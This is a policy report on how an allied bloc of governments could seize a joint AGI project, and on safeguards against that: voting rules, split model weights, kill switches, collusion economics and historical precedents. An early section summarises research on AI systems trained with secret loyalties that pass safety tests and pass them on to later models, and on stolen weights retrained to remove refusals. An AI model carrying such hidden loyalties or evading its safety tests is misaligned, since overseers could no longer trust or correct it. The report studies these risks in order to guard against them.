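# Bloc capture of a multinational AI project by allied member states

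## What a joint AI project is and what seizing it would take

A joint AI project is a single effort to develop the most advanced artificial intelligence (AI) that several governments sponsor and oversee together. No government has publicly announced one, but researchers have proposed it, partly because they argue that shared control makes a project hard for any one government to seize. That protection could fail through bloc capture. A bloc is a group of member states likely to decide together because they are allied, some depend on others, or their interests coincide. It captures the project when its members break the agreed rules to take joint control of the AI systems, the computers or the decisions.

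Suppose that ten people from ten countries each hold a digital key, and that nobody can alter the project's AI unless all ten use theirs. If the keyholders decide independently, anyone trying to seize the AI needs all ten to agree. But if nine of the countries are allies, and their governments decide jointly and instruct their keyholders, only two independent decisions remain, the allies' and the outsider's. If the rules also allow nine keys to suffice, in case somebody falls ill, the allies can act without the outsider. The number of independent decisions needed for a seizure could therefore be ten, two, one or something in between, depending on how allied governments behave and whether keyholders do what their governments tell them.

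Two existing groups make the example more plausible. The Five Eyes is the intelligence-sharing partnership of the United States, the United Kingdom, Canada, Australia and New Zealand. NATO, the North Atlantic Treaty Organization, is a military alliance of North American and European states whose members treat an armed attack on one as an attack on all. The United States, the United Kingdom and Canada belong to both.

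### Why governments might build one together

One motive for a joint project is scale. According to Brookings' *Middle power AI agency* (2026), no "middle power" (a capable state that is not a superpower, such as Canada or Germany) can match American or Chinese AI alone, but such states can keep some choice over their technology by acting together.

The political motive concerns who could restrain the developer. Forethought's *AGI and World Government* (2026), a short note from a research group that studies the arrival of very advanced AI, compares three kinds of developer of artificial general intelligence (AGI), which is AI with roughly the full range of human intellectual abilities. A private company would face a government with far more force, which could monitor the company and if necessary take it over. No one has comparable power over a single government, though other countries could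 bargain for a copy of the AI by threatening war or withholding components that chip factories need. If several governments share real control, the others can oppose one that turns authoritarian. The note presents these as weakly held conclusions from work in progress, and argues only that the danger of authoritarianism makes shared control more desirable than it would otherwise be.

According to the same note, however, a consortium of governments would have more military and economic power than any one of them, might contain the whole supply chain for advanced chips, and would leave fewer potential adversaries outside. Threats from outsiders would therefore restrain it less. A joint project replaces some outside restraint with restraint among its members, and if the members act together, it may have little of either. Forethought prefers a coalition of democracies to a project open to every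 state, and many of the most likely members of such a coalition are already allies.

### How control of AI could become power over states

Developers write down how a very capable AI system should behave in a document, called a constitution or model specification, and train the system to follow it. According to Forethought, the obvious arrangement gives the project's governing board the final decision wherever that document is unclear or needs changing. The board would then control the behaviour of the AI and of the systems the AI builds.

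That matters for states because, if AI can do AI research, each generation can speed up work on the next, and the project might move quickly from AGI to superintelligence (AI far beyond human ability). According to the note, the project could then automate nearly the whole economy, raise an army very fast, disarm other militaries without bloodshed, and stop anyone else from catching up, though the note calls this speculative. The argument is strongest if progress is fast, lasts long and needs little from third parties, and nobody yet knows whether it would meet those conditions.

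*AI-Enabled Coups* (Forethought, 2025), by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, describes a danger from within a state. Even a dictator today needs soldiers to fight, officials to administer and a workforce to keep the economy going, and all of these people can refuse. Sufficiently advanced AI would remove the need to win them over. The paper identifies three ways this could happen.

Leaders could replace personnel with AI systems that are loyal to them alone. They could also train a system to be secretly loyal to one person while still passing its safety tests. A company head with an obedient AI workforce could order it to build this loyalty into the next generation of systems, which would build it into the one after, until the armed forces were using systems with the hidden loyalty. Or a few people could keep the strongest systems to themselves and use them for weapons design,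 hacking and political strategy. Controlling part of an army could be enough, since past coups have succeeded with a few battalions when the plotters could keep other forces from intervening.

In April 2025 the three researchers wrote that all of these routes required AI much more advanced than the systems of the time, and that the two involving loyalty also required governments or militaries to deploy it. They do not expect AI to be slavishly loyal to leaders by default, since there would be pressure to make it follow the law. But they worry that a leader who pushes hard for an exception, for example during a military emergency, may get it.

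They think the risk of a coup is significantly higher when a single project develops the most advanced AI, and they recommend avoiding centralisation unless it is necessary to reduce other dangers. They say governments that do centralise should "coup-proof" the plan. More governments can watch a joint project, but if it is also the only project at the frontier, controlling it would be valuable enough to make a coup worth attempting.

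The argument also limits how much the nationality of the staff can matter. A Brazilian engineer's refusal protects nobody once an AI system does the engineer's job. The rest of this report therefore assumes that people still hold the critical roles. A critical role is a post or key that the project needs to train, alter, release or run its models.

### What a seizer needs

A bloc trying to seize the project could target its governing board, model weights, data centres or staff. The value of each depends on which of the others the bloc already has.

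Representatives of the member states sit on the governing board and decide who may use the AI, what it may do and what the project builds next. Whoever seizes control of the board also gets the help of everyone who follows orders that look lawful, and so needs to corrupt few other people. But staff still have to carry out the board's resolutions.

Model weights are the numbers that make up a trained AI model. Anyone with the weights and enough computers can run the model or train it further, for instance to remove its refusals. The weights are stored as a file, so a thief can copy them and leave the original in place. The members cannot get a stolen copy back, but they still have the model, and the thief must shut them out of it by some other means to gain exclusive power.

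Each data centre that houses the chips for training and running the models stands on the territory of a member, the host state. The host's police can enter the building and its grid supplies the electricity, so it can lock the other members out within hours. What it gains depends on how the project secures the model weights. If they are stored there in readable form, the host gets the model too. If the project encrypts them and splits the keys among people in other countries, the host may get only the hardware, although a model that is running when the police arrive has to be readable somewhere inside the machines.

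The least visible way to seize a project is through its staff. A handful of engineers with the right access could release a model, switch off its safeguards or train in a secret loyalty that their colleagues never notice. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar therefore recommend audits of the models, their training data and the training code, and information security strong enough to stop even a project's senior executives.

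Seizing the project doesn't require all four. A thief with the weights and enough computers at home can ignore the board. A host state can take the weights without a vote if it finds them in readable form in its own data centre. A board majority doesn't need police if the staff obey it. Dividing the keys among ten people from ten countries may protect the weights very well, but it may not stop an order that the board issues in the ordinary way.

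### One official, one state or a bloc

In the simplest case, a single official, perhaps the project's director, seizes the AI for private ends. Every member state loses, including the official's own, so all of them have a reason to stop it and alliances matter little. The difficulty is detecting the seizure in time.

A single state has cruder means, especially if it is the host. An episode in June 2026 shows how quickly a government can act on AI within its jurisdiction. Chan (2026), in *AI executives gather at G7 as Europeans seek checks on American dominance*, reported that a United States order citing national security had barred all non-Americans from the two most advanced models of the American company Anthropic, which then suspended them for every customer. *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (Lawfare, October 2026) dates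 their return to 1 July. The order applied to a private company under domestic law, and no joint project's rules constrained it. But it cut off allies as well as rivals, and a host state could try the same with a shared project.

The natural defence against seizure by a single state is to divide control, with data centres in one country, keyholders from others, and a board on which no member has a majority. A bloc can undo that arrangement without breaking into anything. If one ally has the data centres, another employs the keyholders' former bosses, and several more have the votes, together they may hold every part the designers separated.

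The bloc might not hold together after the seizure. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar observe that a coup leader who began with human supporters could later replace even the closest of them with AI. Whichever government ends up controlling the AI could likewise discard its junior allies. An ally that sees this danger early enough has a reason to refuse to take part at the start.

A bloc may also capture a project lawfully, by outvoting the rest. With one vote per country, nine allies out of ten members win even under a four-fifths rule, and only unanimity or a veto for the tenth member stops them. Forethought favours fixed, weighted voting, because equal votes would give small countries disproportionate power and votes by population would reward whichever country grew fastest. But weighted votes can let a smaller group win. If one large member has 40 per cent of the votes and two of its allies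 have 15 per cent each, the three together have 70 per cent, enough for a two-thirds majority however many others belong.

The same note recommends an interim constitution that members must renegotiate after a set number of years, as the satellite consortium Intelsat did. The reasoning is that people will design better institutions later, with AI to help them. A bloc that effectively controlled the AI when the term ended could also use that control as leverage in the renegotiation.

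Lawful capture breaks no rule, so it is not strictly a seizure. The outvoted members could still lose as much as they would in a seizure, and lawful capture may be harder to resist because engineers can't refuse a valid board decision on the grounds that it is illegal.

### Where things stood in late 2026

Public reports up to early December 2026 describe no joint project of this kind, so evidence about bloc capture has to come from proposals, formal reasoning and institutions that partly resemble one. But governments were discussing AI in groups made up largely of American allies and partners.

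On 17 June 2026 the leaders of the G7, a group of seven large democratic economies, had lunch with the heads of several AI companies at Évian-les-Bains in France. Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind called there for a US-led coalition to shape international AI rules, according to two anonymous CNBC sources cited in *Anthropic and Google DeepMind called for a US-led AI coalition* (Constantin, 2026). Canada backed the idea, but no binding commitment followed. Sam Altman of OpenAI wanted an international forum for testing. *Leading AI Execs Call for U.S.-led Coalition to Set AI Rules* (PYMNTS, 2026), citing one of CNBC's sources, reports that Amodei's list of areas for cooperation included structured access to the most advanced models and chip trade that excluded China.

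The lunch was private, and these accounts are second-hand, but statements made on the record point the same way. Brookings' *G7 should accept AI standards offer, but make it enforceable* (2026) quotes Hassabis asking for "a U.S.-led standards body" that would work closely with other democracies. Chris Lehane, OpenAI's head of global affairs, told reporters that standards could be a pathway to "continued access to the frontier models", according to Axios' *Trump and AI CEOs discuss global AI rules* (2026). These statements concern rules for AI that companies build, and nobody is on record as proposing that the G7 build AI together. Lehane's remark suggests a bargain in which allies follow an American lead and keep their access, which governments in that position may find hard to refuse. The French president, Emmanuel Macron, drew a different lesson from the order against Anthropic, which was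 that one government could simply "turn off the switch", as Nusca (2026) reported in *AI chiefs call for regulation collaboration at the G7 summit*.

Pax Silica, a US-led initiative that began in December 2025, deals with the supply chains behind AI, from minerals and energy to chips and data centres. The *Pax Silica Declaration* encourages partnerships on "frontier foundation models", the most advanced large general-purpose systems, as one item in a long list, but it creates no common laboratory, board or budget. The EU joined in June 2026, and the European Commission's *Commission signs Pax Silica declaration* (2026) describes the aim as stronger supply chains and better coordination "among trusted allies and partners". In *The Purpose and Promise of Pax Silica*, Bean counted 24 countries plus the EU and Taiwan in the initiative after that month's summit, and found few tangible results.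 He notes that critics call it non-binding and centred on the United States.

On 15 November a smaller group of ten governments went further, at least on paper, by signing a San Francisco Declaration on protecting the technology and infrastructure behind advanced AI. *UAE signs San Francisco Declaration for safeguarding sensitive AI technology* (Combs, 2026) lists them as the United States, Australia, India, Israel, Japan, South Korea, Qatar, Singapore, the United Arab Emirates and the United Kingdom. They proposed five working groups but left open how to carry out the commitments, according to *Ten Nations Agree to Secure AI Supply Chains* (Bureaucracy Times, 2026). Only two of the ten belong to NATO and three to the Five Eyes. But Bean describes Pax Silica as a hub with spokes, in which all members share a declaration and each partner has a separate agreement with Washington. A membership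 list could therefore look diverse when judged by formal alliances even if most of the members depended on the same state.

Canada may be nearest to something more ambitious. Chan reported that in June 2026 its government set out a plan to help middle powers and other like-minded states build their own alternative to the dominant AI companies. Canada also has an AI alliance with Germany, a fellow NATO member. *Canada and Germany show what a middle-power AI bet looks like* (Hogg, 2026) presents that alliance as a test of what such states can do together.

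## The case that an allied project is hard to seize

Several researchers argue that a group of allied governments would be a safer owner of advanced AI than any one of them alone. A leader who wanted to misuse the project would have to get past other governments, each with its own voters and courts and something to lose. These researchers mostly compare a joint project with one run by the United States government alone, so they usually have misuse by Washington in mind.

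### A design for restraining the strongest member

The philosopher William MacAskill has drafted the most concrete version, an organisation he calls "Intelsat for AGI", in Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026). He describes the draft as unfinished and its details as almost certainly wrong. In a footnote to the newsletter edition, Forethought's *An international project to develop AGI*, he says he has become more hesitant about whether such a project is desirable, partly because he now thinks it more likely that AI will speed up its own development only modestly.

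Nine countries would found the project. Five are the Five Eyes partners, which already have arrangements for sharing sensitive information. The other four, the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany, are essential to the supply chain for advanced chips, and MacAskill thinks that gives them hard power over AI. He leaves out Taiwan, despite its chip factories, to make China more likely to join later. He leaves out China because he presumes the United States would not accept it. Any country or company could join afterwards by buying a share of the project and agreeing to the rules. MacAskill calls this founding group unjust to most of the world's people, but suspects that nothing broader is feasible.

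Votes follow equity, except that companies that buy equity get no votes. The United States gets 52 per cent, the other eight founders share 15 per cent, and another 10 per cent goes to countries "in good standing", meaning those that have agreed to stop training the most advanced models themselves. Later members can buy the remaining 23 per cent in stages.

An ordinary decision needs a simple majority, so the United States can make it alone. A major decision needs two-thirds of the votes and the agreement of two-thirds of the founders. Major decisions include which company builds the AI, what limits the AI's model specification must respect, when to deploy a model or release its weights, and whether to amend the treaty. MacAskill's draft treaty text requires only two-thirds of the votes, which would protect the smaller founders less. Forethought's *The International AGI Project Series* (2026),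 the introduction to this set of notes, describes a bargain in which other countries get real influence over a few decisions while the United States runs the project from day to day.

The main parts of the design answer different dangers:

| Device | Danger |
|---|---|
| 52 per cent of the votes and half the computing for the United States | Washington refuses to join and builds AGI alone |
| Two-thirds of votes and two-thirds of founders for major decisions | The United States alone decides how the AI behaves and who gets it |
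| Kill switches on the data centres, available to every founder's leaders | The United States takes over the data centres once AGI exists |
| Encrypted model weights, split among the founders | The United States takes over the data centres and gets a usable model with them |
| Very strong information security | Non-members steal the weights and build on them unsafely |
| A ban on members training frontier models outside the project | Competition leaves no time to slow down at dangerous stages |
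| Equity, trade and cheap access for non-members in good standing | Excluded countries turn to theft, racing or brinkmanship |
| A treaty that members must replace within five years of AGI, and by 2045 at the latest | Early decisions become permanent |

MacAskill suggests splitting the weights using Shamir's secret sharing, a standard way of dividing a digital key. For nine founders, any six of whom can unlock the model, the method hides the key as one point on a curve and gives each founder a different point. Six points determine the curve, so any six founders can reconstruct it and read off the key, but five who pool their points learn nothing about the key.

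MacAskill doubts that the United States would tolerate the kill switches. He credits Lukas Finnveden with a milder alternative, in which each founder would own a fraction of the project's chips and could destroy that fraction if it thought others were breaking the agreement.

MacAskill argues that Washington would accept this arrangement because allies would share the cost, bring researchers and put the United States first in the queue for scarce chips. They could also threaten to withhold the machines that make those chips, or to bar their citizens from working on American AI projects. He would like a small group of other democracies to form a coalition before approaching Washington, so that by acting together they could bargain harder and later be a stronger check on American power.

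The model for the voting rules is Intelsat, the consortium that the United States and its partners founded in 1964 to own a global system of communications satellites. *Interim Arrangements for a Global Commercial Communications Satellite System* (*The American Journal of International Law*, 1965) lists the founding shares, which determined each member's votes. The United States had 61.0 per cent, the United Kingdom 8.4, and France and West Germany 6.1 each. Under the treaty, published by the UK Foreign Office as *Agreement establishing Interim Arrangements for a Global Commercial Communications Satellite System* (1966), members were to seek unanimity and otherwise decide by majority, which the United States had on its own. But on fourteen listed matters, the votes in favour had to exceed the largest member's by at least 12.5 percentage points, so the United States needed partners.

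The drafters seem to have had blocs in mind. If members could not agree within sixty days on certain budgets, contracts, launches or the type of satellite, the margin fell from 12.5 points to 8.5. Canada, Australia and Japan together had exactly 8.5 per cent. MacAskill and Rose Hadshar explain in Forethought's *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025) that the European countries negotiated together to increase their bargaining power, and that the United States insisted on including Canada, Australia and Japan as a counterweight. With the support of all three, the United States could outvote a united Europe on these matters after the sixty days, but it could not act alone.

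In practice Intelsat's members made most decisions unanimously, and the permanent agreement that took effect in 1973 capped the American vote at 40 per cent. This is decent evidence that a dominant country will share some control over a valuable technology with its allies. It is much weaker evidence about seizure, because armed forces set up their own classified satellite systems and nobody could have used Intelsat's satellites to overpower a government.

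### Why allies might refuse to help

MacAskill gives two reasons for expecting a coalition of democracies to resist authoritarianism better than a single democracy would. First, each country will fear that the others might disempower it, so the members will probably demand checks and balances. Second, few leaders of democracies want authoritarian rule, so the median leader in a group is much less likely to want it than a leader picked at random.

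A hypothetical example shows how strong the argument about the median leader could be. Suppose that each of nine leaders independently has a one-in-ten chance of wanting autocratic power. If one of their countries builds the AI alone, the risk is one in ten. The chance that a majority of the nine want autocratic power is less than one in a thousand.

This argument depends mainly on two assumptions. The first is that the allied countries choose their leaders independently. If the same political mood brings similar leaders to power in several of them at once, the risk rises back towards one in ten. The second is that all nine leaders have an equal say, which they do not under MacAskill's voting rules. The American president alone has a majority on ordinary decisions, so the median leader's wishes hardly matter. The argument is stronger for major decisions, which need the smaller founders' votes.

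MacAskill and Hadshar also want several governments to share control, so that if one turns authoritarian, the others can oppose it. They argue separately that those governments should be democracies, partly because including every country might increase the risk of authoritarianism. Their note on world government for Forethought cites a survey of 24 countries in which 64 per cent of people thought rule by a strong leader or the military would be a good way to govern. In the countries most likely to join the project, the figure was 31 per cent. That difference supports a preference for democracies, but 31 per cent is still a large minority, and the respondents were citizens, not the leaders who would sit on the board.

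A different argument is based on how hard it is to keep a plot secret. In *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, Belfield (2024) proposes a partnership between the United States government, its allies and the leading Western AI companies. He compares it to the F-35 fighter programme, which the United States leads and several allies help to fund. He thinks a joint project with China is neither feasible nor desirable, because the technology has too many military uses and the risk of theft is too high.

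Belfield contrasts his proposed partnership with the Manhattan Project. The American government put much of the money into a secret account and hid it from the Cabinet, the vice-president and Congress, and the public did not debate the race for the bomb or its use. An allied AI project could hardly work like that, because several countries would argue in public over such a large expense, and neither allies nor companies would invest without some insight into the work and clear terms for sharing the results. A national leader planning a surprise attack with the AI would have to win over these allies and companies secretly, which Belfield thinks would be hard.

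The partners would also have to exchange evidence, including when a large training run was due to start, how long it would last, and how much computing power and which data it would use. That would make a run harder to hide than in a national project. People would also have to defend risky decisions to others who had seen the evidence, whereas subordinates in a closed hierarchy might just carry out an order from the top.

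Finally, members could leave. Belfield uses the economist Albert Hirschman's terms "voice" and "exit": an ally can object to the project's actions, and if that fails it can withdraw. Withdrawal would hurt the United States because the allies have things it needs, including Dutch chip-making equipment, British and Canadian researchers, and cheap electricity in Canada, France and Scandinavia. The most dissatisfied allies might combine these into a rival project. But Belfield regards a rival project as very much a second-best option, and he doubts that Japan, South Korea or Taiwan could find another protector against China if Washington threatened to stop defending them.

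Belfield concedes that Washington would more likely make the decisions and notify or consult the others, because formal votes or a need for consensus could lead to deadlock or leave the United States outvoted. The data centres would be in the United States, with American security agencies guarding them and vetting the staff. The allies would restrain Washington through what they knew and what they could withdraw. Even so, he ranks an allied project above both a private and a national one for resistance to misuse, though last for feasibility.

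In *AI-Enabled Coups*, Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar want a centralised project to be overseen by several governmental bodies, including legislative committees and courts, and "ideally by allied nations", as part of their plan to "coup-proof" it. They mention the wartime Quebec Agreement as a model for dividing decisions between countries. It created a joint American, British and Canadian committee to manage the development of nuclear weapons.

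Belfield's account of that precedent is less reassuring. He writes that Britain and Canada mainly gave research and some scientists to what was in effect an American project, and that the United States excluded them from decisions and denied them the bomb after the war. If he is right, an ally can have a seat on a committee without much control over the weapon.

### Leaving the superpowers out

Another way to stop the United States from dominating a joint project is to build it without the United States. *A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development* (Abecassis, Barry and colleagues, 2025), a memo on the website of Oxford's AI Governance Initiative, proposes a partnership of "bridge powers", countries with substantial AI talent, data and computing that are too small to stay at the frontier alone. Neither the United States nor China would take part.

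They mainly fear outsiders. A country that relies on American or Chinese AI becomes dependent on a supplier that can steal its data, degrade the service or cut it off. A country that limits its use of foreign AI to avoid this may fall behind economically and militarily. According to the memo, the United States controls about 75 per cent of the world's AI computing capacity, China 15 per cent and the EU 5 per cent. But 87 of the 100 most-cited machine-learning researchers come from or work in other countries, and the memo expresses the hope that a well-funded project could bring many of them home.

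The memo recommends distributing decision-making power and having the member states oversee an appointed leadership that has operational freedom. It has no counterpart to MacAskill's split weights or kill switches, and it leaves the detailed choices to the founders. In a footnote, Abecassis and colleagues observe that a single state faces few internal obstacles to withholding the technology from others, while members with differing strategic interests would find it harder to sustain a blanket refusal. The same reasoning applies to blocs, because it depends on how much the members' interests differ and not only on how many members there are.

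Leaving out the United States removes the member most able to outvote or pressure the rest. Alliances among the members would remain, since a partnership built around European computing centres would probably include many EU and NATO members. The project would also still depend on Washington. The memo acknowledges that the partnership would need American-designed chips and assumes that it could keep buying them.

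### When several members act together

Most of these arguments are about one government breaking the rules while the others resist. It is unclear how well they apply if several members plan the seizure together.

The scarcity of would-be autocrats is the weakest safeguard against bloc capture, because leaders who seize the project together may have no wish to rule as dictators at home. In a crisis, they might believe they are protecting democracy by keeping the AI away from a rival, or from a partner they no longer trust, and many of their voters might agree. The argument that other governments can oppose an offender also weakens as more governments join the offender. In MacAskill's design, every founder is a Five Eyes partner or a treaty ally of the United States, so it isn't obvious which of them would stay outside an American-led bloc.

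The fear of disempowerment is more useful because it can deter junior members of the bloc, whom the larger allies might discard after a seizure. But the same fear could lead a government to join a seizure that it expects to succeed even without its help. MacAskill expects countries to join an American-led project partly for a similar reason, because those left out of AGI might, at worst, lose all their power.

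Belfield's point about secrecy gets stronger as the plot grows, since every extra government is another possible source of a leak. If each partner independently has a one-in-five chance of exposing the plan, one partner has an 80 per cent chance of keeping it secret, but five partners have only about a one-in-three chance. Close allies may keep secrets better than this calculation assumes, and Belfield counts the Five Eyes' experience of protecting shared secrets as an advantage of working with allies. A bloc that acts openly, for example by declaring an emergency, doesn't need secrecy.

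Sharing evidence can still expose a bloc, as long as a member outside it sees the evidence and can act on it. In Belfield's version of the project, a member outside the bloc could discover the plan but might be able to do little except publicise it, because Washington makes the decisions and guards the buildings.

The threat to leave is a weaker safeguard against a bloc than against a single state. When one state misbehaves, departing allies can take away money, staff and supplies. When most of the allies are in the bloc, the few who leave may take very little, and their departure removes the bloc's remaining opponents from the board. Leaving may also be slow. The Intelsat treaty allowed a member to withdraw on three months' notice, with continuing liability for some costs, and three months could be a long time if AI were improving rapidly. A single supplier could still have a lot of leverage.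 If the Netherlands refused to take part, the bloc would lose access to ASML, the Dutch company whose chip-making machines no one else can yet replace. But MacAskill and Hadshar note that this leverage could fade if the United States developed its own industry, or once it owned enough chips to build AGI.

MacAskill and Hadshar could also reply that capture by democracies would be much less bad than capture by a dictator. In their note on world government for Forethought, they calculate that moving from one person in charge to a hundred million people with representation is a gain of eight orders of magnitude, while going from hundreds of millions to all eight billion adds only about one more. They use this to argue for a coalition of democracies over global democracy, but it also applies to a bloc that remains democratic. The argument offers little to people outside the bloc, who would have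 no vote and no way to enforce promises made to them.

Some of the protections in MacAskill's design are easy to adapt for use against blocs. He suggests in his draft treaty that the model specification should prevent the AI from being loyal to any single country or person. Taken literally, that would allow loyalty to a group of countries, but a few extra words would rule this out. The split weights already protect against small blocs, because decrypting the model takes at least six founders.

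The kill switches could be the strongest defence, since one founder outside the bloc might be enough to stop all the others. That works only if each founder can operate the switches without anyone else's consent. MacAskill's proposal gives every founder's leaders access but doesn't specify whether they could act alone. Finnveden's milder version, in which each founder can destroy only its own chips, would lose most of this strength because the bloc would keep all of its chips. Neither version can destroy a readable copy of the weights that the bloc has already moved elsewhere.

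## The case that allied members act as one party

The safeguards in MacAskill's and Belfield's designs work best if each government makes up its own mind, which allied governments may not do. They share enemies, can talk securely and owe each other favours, which makes it easier for them to agree on a seizure. As with the ten keyholders, a project with many members might then have only one or two independent parties, meaning states or groups whose decision on whether to join a seizure doesn't follow from another's.

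Some researchers design technical safeguards around blocs. Aarne and Petrie (2025), in *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, study AI chips with an added security processor that could prove to other countries what the chip has done. If countries can't agree on one trusted processor, each device could contain two, made by different blocs, and shut down whenever their outputs disagree. A hidden flaw in one processor would then achieve nothing on its own. Aarne and Petrie think this would be most feasible with only a few blocs, ideally two, whose members trust each other but not the other side. A country outside both blocs could also trust the device if it trusted them not to collude. Because Britain and Canada are allies, a pair of processors from those two countries would reassure an outsider much less than a pair from opposing blocs, even though it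 would satisfy a rule requiring two countries.

### What it takes to organise a plot

A government that wants help seizing the project has to find willing partners, discuss the plan in secret, agree on how to divide the gains, trust its partners' promises, and survive if the plan fails. Trouble with any of these can end the plot, and an alliance helps with all of them.

A government seeking partners for a seizure risks exposing its plan if it approaches the wrong one. A common enemy reduces this risk. Allies have already told each other which states they fear, so the government can guess who will listen. It can also present the seizure as defence, for example by proposing to move the model before a rival steals it. Because allies routinely plan for emergencies, it could raise the idea as a contingency and drop it if anyone objected.

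The partners then need to talk without other countries noticing. Two rival governments would have to set up a private channel, and their meetings might look unusual. Officials from the Five Eyes countries already exchange secrets as part of their normal work, so an extra conversation wouldn't stand out.

Governments with no other dealings with each other would find it hard to divide the gains, because they would have to divide control of the AI itself. Allies can compensate each other with things outside the project. The leader might offer a junior ally cheaper fighter aircraft, a trade concession or support in a border dispute. An ally with little interest in AI might join to get the aircraft, and the project's auditors would find no record of the deal in its accounts.

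No court would enforce a bargain between member states to capture the project, so each partner has to believe the others will keep it. Allies expect to deal with each other for decades, and an ally that breaks a promise about AI could lose intelligence, weapons or trade that it needs. This makes its promise more believable than one from a country outside the alliance.

Finally, a government that tried to capture the project alone and failed might face expulsion, sanctions or even war. A junior ally can hope that the bloc's leader will protect it, and if most members took part, few would be left to punish anyone. An ally that relies on American troops may also see refusing to join as the more dangerous choice, because it worries more about angering Washington than about breaking the project's rules.

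A moderate advantage at each step can make a large difference overall. Suppose unallied states have an even chance of getting through each of the five steps. They will get through all five about 3 per cent of the time. If an alliance raises each chance to nine in ten, the figure becomes 59 per cent. These numbers are invented, and the steps aren't independent, since governments that trust each other also talk more freely. Even if collusion is easy, it may never happen if the allies have little to gain from it.

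### Side contracts

Economists have studied a similar problem inside organisations. In *Hierarchies and Bureaucracies*, Tirole (1985) argues that coalitions can considerably reduce supervision and communication in a hierarchy. In the standard example, an owner hires a supervisor to report on a worker. If the supervisor finds evidence that would hurt the worker, the worker may pay the supervisor to suppress it. Economists call this private agreement a side contract because it exists alongside the official contracts and doesn't involve the owner.

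Side contracts can defeat rules that would work if everyone acted alone. A supervisor who gets a bonus for reporting honestly on a worker, and nothing for silence, will report. But if the two can make a private deal, the supervisor compares the bonus with a share of what the worker would gain from silence.

Suppose an official from one member state inspects a data centre that another member runs. The project pays the inspector's government 10 for reporting a violation, while the operator's government gains 30 if nobody reports it. The operator's government would give up as much as 30 to keep the violation hidden, but secrecy, delay and the risk of exposure reduce the value of any secret payment. If the two governments rarely deal with each other, they might lose 80 per cent of it, so the inspector's government could receive at most 6 and would do better to report. Allies who trade favours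 regularly might lose only 20 per cent, which makes silence worth up to 24. The project would then have to raise its reward above 24 to get an honest report.

The reward for honesty has to exceed the colluders' gain multiplied by the share of a secret payment that reaches the other side. If the gain is lasting power over other states, the project probably couldn't afford a large enough reward. It would instead have to reduce what a seizure could achieve, or choose inspectors who would be difficult to strike a private deal with.

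The share of a secret payment that is lost may also change with the size of the deal. *Transaction Costs of Collusion and Organizational Design* (2004) concludes that the costs of colluding depend on the stakes and on the parties' attitudes to risk. Two governments that lose little when they exchange small favours might therefore lose much more when they arrange a seizure, particularly if one of them is cautious.

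In Laffont and Martimort's model in *Collusion and Delegation*, collusion causes no trouble in a centralised organisation if the person at the top can communicate with everyone without limits. Roughly, that person can adjust each party's terms until the parties gain nothing from a private deal. When communication is limited, the person at the top can't fully tailor the terms to each party, and terms good enough to keep everyone in the organisation may also leave room for collusion. An international project would probably resemble the limited case, because treaties often give many members the same rights and duties, and a governing board can't adjust its terms for secrets that governments refuse to disclose.

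In these models, a company's owner is not part of the deal between the supervisor and the worker and wants to prevent it. In a joint project, however, the governments that might collude also sit on the board that writes the rules. If the bloc has a majority, it can reduce the inspector's reward or appoint a more agreeable inspector.

### The Baruch Plan and the Soviet objection

Governments argued about a hostile majority in 1946, when they tried to put atomic energy under international control. The United States was then the only country with atomic bombs. On 14 June its delegate, Bernard Baruch, presented a plan to the United Nations Atomic Energy Commission. His speech, reproduced in Atomic Archive's *The Baruch Plan* (1946), proposed an international authority that would own or manage every atomic activity that could endanger world security. Once the controls worked, the United States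 would stop making bombs and dispose of the ones it had. The authority would recruit staff for their competence and, as far as possible, from many countries.

Baruch wanted severe penalties for any country that broke the rules, including by seizing one of the authority's plants. Under the United Nations Charter, each of the five permanent members of the Security Council (the United States, the Soviet Union, the United Kingdom, France and China) could veto a penalty. Baruch proposed to remove the veto in such cases because, he told the commission, "the bomb does not wait upon debate." A country that seized a plant might produce a bomb within twelve months, or sooner if it had prepared in secret.

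At the end of December, the twelve-member commission voted ten to none to approve a report containing Baruch's rule, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining, according to a newspaper account in Columbia Journalism School's *1946*. Moscow objected to much more than the veto, which the account described as the only major point of disagreement.

*Russia Wants Atomic Bombs All Destroyed*, a press report in New Zealand's online newspaper archive, Papers Past, summarises a speech that the Soviet delegate Andrei Gromyko gave to the Security Council on 5 March 1947. Gromyko expected the atomic control body to have a majority that might make one-sided decisions, and he said the Soviet Union could not count on that majority's goodwill. He refused to let such a body interfere in a country's economic life and insisted that only the Security Council, where Moscow had a veto, should punish violators.

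Gromyko's argument depended only on the other governments regularly agreeing with Washington when Soviet interests were at stake. They didn't have to take orders from Washington or belong to a formal alliance. NATO did not yet exist, and the ten governments that voted for the report included Egypt and Mexico. The vote itself is poor evidence of a bloc, though, because ten independent governments could each have decided that the plan was good.

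The American delegate, Warren Austin, replied a few days later. According to Papers Past's *U.S. Refutes Soviet on Atomic Issue and Carries U.N.O*, he told the Council that the Soviet alternative would provoke an atomic arms race and might encourage war. He also denied that the United States wanted a monopoly. American officials had argued earlier that removing the veto was compatible with the Charter because every country would accept the new rule freely when it signed the treaty. None of this gave Moscow much reason to expect fair treatment from a majority it could not outvote, since a country that signs a treaty freely can still lose every important vote afterwards.

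The Soviet Union had other reasons to refuse. It was building its own bomb, which it tested in 1949. The University of Maryland's *Baruch Plan for International Control of Atomic Energy*, a collection of Soviet documents, describes Stalin and his foreign minister, Molotov, as following the negotiations closely without necessarily believing that an agreement was possible or desirable. A different voting rule might therefore not have changed the Soviet answer. But Gromyko's objection could be correct even if it wasn't the main reason the Soviet Union refused.

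The disagreement exposed a difficulty for any joint project. A majority that disliked the Soviet Union could have punished it if it had no veto, but a veto would have let it break the rules and block its own punishment. An AI project might solve part of this problem by giving a member outside the bloc a veto over changing or releasing models, but no vote when the board judges that member's conduct. The bloc could still falsely accuse that member of a violation, so both sides would need to trust whoever established the facts.

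### Spreading the plants

In early 1946, a group of consultants under David Lilienthal prepared *The Acheson-Lilienthal Report* (reproduced by Atomic Archive) for a US government committee under Dean Acheson. They doubted that an international authority could defend an atomic plant against seizure by the host country's army, and thought a United Nations guard could be little more than a token.

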